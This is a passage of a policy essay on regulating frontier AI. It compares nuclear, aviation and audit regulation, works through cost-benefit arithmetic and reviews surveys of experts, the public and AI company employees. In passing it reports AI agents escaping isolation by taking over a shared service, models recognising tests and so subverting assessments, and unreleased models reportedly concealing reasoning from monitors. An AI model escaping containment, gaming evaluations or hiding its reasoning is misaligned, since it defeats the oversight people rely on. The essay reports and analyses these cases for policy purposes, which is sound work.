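Regulators in older industries had more time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) safety goals grew out of the action plan that followed the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, according to the NRC's *Task V.A*. The NRC proposed a policy in 1982, began a two-year evaluation in 1983 and adopted the final policy in August 1986. Reactors changed little in those seven years, a period longer than the four years ChatGPT has existed.

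Aircraft also have parts whose failure rates engineers can measure. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, and engineers can calculate this without 10 billion hours of test flights. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains why this doesn't work for a current AI model. Developers fit billions of values to data instead of assembling the model from parts they understand, and they have no blueprint of the result. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so having one copy monitor another isn't like having two independent systems.

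Testing alone can't show that an AI agent will almost never cause a catastrophe. To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes one less than once in a billion hours, a developer would have to run it for about 3 billion hours without a catastrophe. Even with 20,000 agents running day and night, this would take 17 years, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the risk of losing control is especially hard to estimate because relevant historical data are lacking.

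This is a good argument against holding AI developers to aviation's numerical failure rate, but a poor one against having rules. The FAA doesn't set a failure rate for everything either. Too many things can lead to an evacuation for it to define suitable scenarios for calculating the reliability of some evacuation equipment, so it requires particular design features or demonstrations instead. For complex systems that depend on software, it also relies on checks of how the manufacturer developed them.

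The rule against single points of failure could carry over to AI most easily. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out by taking over one shared service. An inspector could have asked what would happen if that service failed, and required a second barrier, without estimating the likelihood of failure. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they compared, including finance and submarine operations, combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the rest. They concede that the opacity of AI models makes firm guarantees difficult. Such guarantees are probably easier to give for the isolation around a model than for the model's behaviour.

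When the NRC can't estimate a risk precisely, it can demand a larger safety margin, according to its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that AI developers often leave out such a margin, although the EU's Code of Practice calls for one. Many developers instead assess "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to a baseline such as a competitor's model. However, the baseline moves. If each of five successive releases is 20% riskier than the one before, every step may look small, but the last model is about two and a half times as risky as the starting point.

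Aviation may also be too lenient a model, because it became safe partly by investigating crashes. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argues that frontier AI safety frameworks fall short of the standards in mature fields, even though the worst cases in those fields are much smaller. It adds that the systems in those fields can't subvert their own assessments. AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which a nuclear reactor can't do. People who find extinction far-fetched will not accept the argument about worst cases, but the problem of systems subverting their assessments applies to smaller harms too.

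### Standards that the audited company didn't write

Financial auditing is a better precedent for the White House accord's external auditors. A listed company prepares its own accounts, and an outside firm checks them against accounting standards that neither wrote. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created a separate board in 2002 to set auditing standards and inspect audit firms. In 2000, Enron's auditor had earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for the company.

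AI auditing has no comparable body of standards. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, said at a debate that legislators must first define what an AI audit would measure (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He suggested building on the work of bodies like the International Organization for Standardization. At the same debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, raised the problem of companies choosing and paying their own auditors.

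Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the other. If Alder raised its limit on missed requests from 1% to 5%, even an honest auditor who checked only whether Alder followed its own framework would approve either limit. If an outside standard set the limit at 1%, the auditor would have to reject the 5% limit, but might be reluctant to if Alder could hire someone else next year. Financial regulators have worked on both problems for decades, and audit scandals still happen. Financial auditors also have an easier task in one respect, because they mostly examine sales and debts that already exist, while a safety auditor has to judge what a model might do.

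### How much companies spend on safety

Frontier developers don't publish comparable figures for how much money, staff or computing power they devote to safety and to making models more capable. Their announcements are hard to interpret. Anthropic recently moved staff to alignment and security projects, but it didn't give its total staff or the number already on those projects, so the share working on them can't be calculated. In 2023, OpenAI promised a new team for controlling superhuman AI 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. If a company's computing power grows tenfold, that amount falls to 2% of the new total. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

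There is also no agreed definition of safety work. Suppose Alder has 1,000 technical employees. Forty study loss of control, 60 test for dangerous capabilities, 100 protect the company's systems against theft and 100 train models to refuse harmful requests. Alder could truthfully say that 4% of its technical staff work on safety, counting only the first group, or 30%, counting all four. The larger figure includes work that also helps the business, because protection against theft guards trade secrets and training a model to behave well makes it easier to sell.

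Without spending data, nobody can estimate how much risk another billion dollars removes. That was the most important unknown in the spending model besides the company's share of the harm. Still, a high share of spending on safety wouldn't prove that a company is safe, and the FAA and NRC set targets for results rather than budgets.

### Estimates of what regulation costs

The available cost estimates come mostly from opponents of regulation, and few concern frontier models. ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group, cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up 17.22% of the total cost of building a regulated AI system. The percentage appears to come from a 2021 study for the European Commission, which compared compliance costs of about €29,000 with a system that cost €170,000. Applying 17% to a model that costs $1 billion would be a mistake, because the cost of documentation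 and testing doesn't rise in proportion to the cost of computing power.

Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a Common Sense Institute projection that Colorado's AI law would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. That law covers algorithmic discrimination, so the projection is little help in estimating the cost of testing a frontier model or isolating its agents.

The most ambitious estimate is in CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), where chief economist Trevor Wagener claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

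The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper government contracts. Wagener uses a figure from CCIA's own research, a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI, and assumes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%. He multiplies the two to get 3% and applies that to $1.3 trillion of professional services over ten years. The calculation is correct only if 20 more workers in every 100 adopt AI. If 40 in 100 already use it and adoption rises by a fifth, only eight more adopt it, and the saving falls to about $16 billion.

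The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts from Penn Wharton's estimate that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion a year, and takes the government's usual 17.3% share. That estimate covers the whole effect of AI, but Wagener's table credits all of it to preemption, as if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained. His own assumption about adoption suggests a much smaller number. If preemption makes the gain 20% larger, it accounts for a sixth of the total, or about $94 billion.

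Even this figure depends on a 20% effect that nobody has measured. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also notes that the claim rests on CCIA's own assumptions rather than an independent estimate. The figure covers state AI laws of every kind, of which CCIA counted 131 in 2025 alone, while only three states have laws on frontier developers. It also doesn't account for any harm the laws prevent. Schruers is more convincing when he argues more narrowly that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and could lead some services to leave a state.

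SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time for good evidence on how it affects investment and market entry. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so the law evidently didn't deter its investors, but nobody can observe what the company would have been worth without it. The closest evidence comes from research on the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. In a study of Google's app store, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and that launches of new ones fell by half. This shows that digital regulation can have large costs, but the GDPR covered almost every app developer in Europe, including hobbyists, whereas SB 53 requires frameworks only from large companies.

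### When a rule pays for itself

If a rule costs $C$ a year and lowers the yearly chance of a loss $L$ by $\Delta p$, its benefits exceed its costs when

$$\Delta p \times L > C$$

A rule that costs $1 billion a year and guards against a $100 billion loss breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by one percentage point, for example from 3% to 2%. If the chance starts at 0.5%, the rule can't pay for itself even if it eliminates the risk. The table shows what share of the risk the rule would have to remove to break even.

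| Yearly chance without the rule | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1% | Can't break even | 100% | 10% |

The rule appears well worth its cost at the top right of the table and a waste of money at the bottom left. Four years without a catastrophe are consistent with every row. The choice of column depends partly on how a government values lives. At about $14 million per life, close to the US Department of Transportation's figure, $100 billion corresponds to about 7,000 deaths.

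The cost is also uncertain, because compliance may be the smaller part of it. If the rule also slowed the spread of useful AI enough to lose 1% of Penn Wharton's $660 billion gain, it would cost another $6.6 billion a year. To break even, it would then have to lower the chance of a $100 billion loss by 7.6 percentage points instead of one. A rule on how developers isolate their test agents would hardly slow customers down, but a long wait before every release might. A rule that requires what companies already do adds little cost, and little safety beyond preventing them from stopping.

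The calculation is less speculative for harms that happen every year. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime does $500 billion of damage a year worldwide (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). A rule that cost $1 billion would pay for itself by reducing that damage by 0.2%, or by 1% at the low end of the range. The estimate includes spending on defence, though, so a rule that made companies buy better security could appear to increase the damage.

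*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify. British nuclear regulation limits the role of such analysis. A risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and can take costs into account. Under the same limits, Alder would have to cut its yearly risk of an attack from 1.1% to 0.01% before it could argue that further safeguards were too expensive.

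## What experts, employees and the public say

No regulator has set limits for AI like those Britain has for nuclear plants. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), however, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to judge how large 24 kinds of AI risk are. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds in late 2025, and could revise their answers after seeing others' reasoning.

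The experts think 18 of the 24 risks each have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if current trends continue, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). They think reasonable, cost-effective measures beyond the current ones would reduce that number to five. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* lists the five as dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

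The 10% is easy to misread. A catastrophe in this study means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. Cybercrime already does an estimated $500 billion of damage a year, so if losses are counted cumulatively over five years, AI would reach the financial threshold by increasing that damage by 4%. The panel also consists of AI risk specialists, and people who think the risk is small are less likely to choose that career.

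### Surveys of AI researchers

Broader surveys include people who build or study AI but don't specialise in its dangers. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed AI experts in the United States in 2024. AI Impacts, a research group that has polled the field since 2016, published its fourth round in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers who had published papers online. The news site Cybernews ran a small survey after the incidents of summer 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

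| Survey | Asked in | Respondents | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | August–October 2024 | 1,013 | 56% worry more that the government will regulate AI too little than too much |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 (10% response rate) | 72% want more safety research; 34% prefer slower progress, 34% faster and 29% the current pace |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 (7.6% response rate) | 87% think the benefits outweigh or balance the risks; 3% worry most about existential risk |
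| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 | Nearly 40% want to slow the most advanced systems |

Pew came closest to asking whether regulation is sufficient. AI Impacts asked instead about safety research and the pace of AI progress. Most of its respondents wanted more safety research, but only a third wanted slower progress.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of surveyed researchers thought the field should give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. This doesn't show that nothing has improved, because respondents compare what they want with what exists at the time. Most researchers could still want more safety research even if it had grown tenfold since 2016.

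The low response rates are a bigger problem. Suppose researchers who want more safety research were twice as likely to answer AI Impacts as those who don't. If $x$ is their true share of the field, then

$$\frac{2x}{2x + (1-x)} = 0.72, \quad\text{so}\quad x \approx 56\%$$

That is still a majority, but if they were three times as likely as others to answer, their true share would be only 46%. The 7.6% response rate in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the 4,260 people in the analysis are only 4.3% of those invited. Both surveys are probably weak evidence of what people at the frontier companies think. AI Impacts thinks its survey underrepresents their researchers because these companies publish less than they used to, and 77% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents work at universities or research organisations.

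People cite the two surveys for opposite conclusions. In AI Impacts' survey, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3% named existential risk. Both results can be right, because a researcher may think there is a 10% chance of disaster in the long run and still worry more about fraud happening now. Including closely related answers about alignment and control, advanced AI and human disempowerment would raise the 3% to about 10%, or slightly less if some people gave more than one of these answers. Another 11% worried most about malicious use, which could include anything from fake videos to biological weapons.

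Nearly all these answers predate the attack on Hugging Face. The Cybernews survey is more recent, but it had only 103 respondents, so its 40% figure has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result doesn't necessarily conflict with the Cybernews figure, because it includes people who want to stop. Neither survey is good evidence that opinion has shifted since AI Impacts found 34% in favour of slower progress, because the surveys asked different people different questions.

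### Whom the public trusts

In Pew's 2024 survey, 59% of US adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. The experts surveyed were only slightly more confident, with 55% doubting the companies and 53% the government. Even so, 58% of the public worried more about too little regulation than too much.

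Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, 89% of people in India trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. General trust in government probably explains part of the difference, so we can't use these figures to judge which country regulates AI best.

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll used different wording, which may explain much of the range.

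In September 2026, the pollster Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico about pausing AI development. Between 45% and 51% agreed that AI is advanced enough and that further development should pause to reduce the risks, while between 31% and 40% wanted development to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany, according to Dima (2026), *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*. Neither answer quite fit people who wanted development to continue under stricter rules. Many people also want things that are hard to combine. Among Americans who voted for Trump in 2024, 44% supported a pause and 40% opposed one, but nearly half also said the United States must not fall behind other countries, even if staying ahead means taking risks.

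These majorities matter more for the tolerance test than for judging whether a safeguard works, which polls can't settle. How much risk to accept in return for the benefits of AI is partly a question of values, and the people who would bear the risk have a claim to answer it. So far, pollsters have mostly asked whether people are worried, and rarely what level of risk they would accept or what they would give up to reduce it.

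In an NBC News exit poll for the November 2026 US midterm elections, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" one. Lau and colleagues conclude that voters appear to have given legislators a mandate to address AI policy. But it is easy to read too much into the result, because a voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about rogue agents could give the same answer, and the question didn't ask whether developers should face audits, licences or any other safety rule.

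Other answers suggest that many voters were thinking about their neighbourhoods. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 76% of respondents in the same exit poll opposed a new data centre in their community. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes a separate August survey in which 1,000 Americans explained their views in their own words: 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, although one of them wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deploy it on a massive scale. A law that kept data centres away from where people live might satisfy many of these voters without making any AI model safer.

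### What employees say

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later 1,386. The signatories include Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026).

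The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories fear that AI systems that automate AI research could improve faster than people can understand or control them. They want governments to be able to "buy time" if this happens. Shivam stresses in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that the signatories are not asking for a pause or for slower work on today's models.

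People who are satisfied with the safeguards on current models could therefore sign the letter. But they would also have to accept its claim, quoted in Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*, that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier. People who run the companies are admitting this even though every safety framework with a pause commitment assumes that a company can slow down when it needs to. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no company or country is willing to stop unilaterally. The race models predict the same thing, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its pause commitment.

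Critics can point out that signatories give up little by signing the letter, since it calls for government action and binds no company. The letter may also serve national interests. China has called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

Nobody knows what share of employees agree with the letter, because staff who disagreed had no opposing letter to sign. The number of signatures also depends on how risky signing is, and signing this letter was fairly safe once the chief executive or chief scientist had signed. Two years earlier, only 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and six of them stayed anonymous, The Hill reported.

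According to SCL, former employees questioned the industry's safety culture before the House of Commons committee behind *Guardrails for growth* and said that commercial pressure, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns. If they are right, most employees' public silence is weak evidence that they are satisfied. Former employees aren't a neutral sample either, since people who leave in protest are more likely to testify than people who leave for a better salary.

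Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

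By November, employees at both companies were reportedly questioning whether their most capable unreleased models could ever be released safely. Business Standard, citing Axios, adds that some of these models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning from human monitors. The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't test the models, so the claim is hard to check. But anonymous employees also told Reuters about the German wiki before OpenAI confirmed it, so such sources shouldn't be dismissed.

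Insiders are most useful when they report what they have seen, such as a test result, an ignored warning or an instruction to keep quiet. A regulator with access could verify these reports. Working at a laboratory gives insiders much less advantage in estimating the chance of human extinction, because nobody has observed anything comparable.

### Those who think the alarm is exaggerated

Some prominent researchers and executives reject the alarm about AI. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has long dismissed the idea that AI will wipe out humanity. Jensen Huang of Nvidia complained in January 2026 that "doomer" stories about AI had done a lot of damage. Huang has a commercial interest because Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI models, but the executives who warn about AI also have products to sell.

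British legislators have disagreed among themselves about which AI risks should come first. In 2024, a House of Lords committee called the government's "apocalyptic concerns" exaggerated, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. The committee wanted more attention to near-term threats such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material. Someone who holds that view could still think that companies do too little about cyberattacks.

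Other critics object to the surveys themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking researchers to put a probability on extinction makes the danger seem more credible than it is. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that its 2023 survey asked about such outcomes in four ways, and that the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. The similar answers make it unlikely that one badly worded question produced the result, but they don't fully answer the objection, because all four versions asked for a number and people who have no idea may choose a small round one.

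In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups' estimates still differed by a factor of eight after months of exchanging arguments.

Expert forecasts of AI's capabilities have also changed quickly. AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later and 2042 in the latest round. AI Impacts also asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation. The answer was 2098, and AI Impacts isn't sure why the answers to the two questions are so far apart.

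Such errors can also make AI look more dangerous than it is. In the 2025 biology trial, forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with help from AI.
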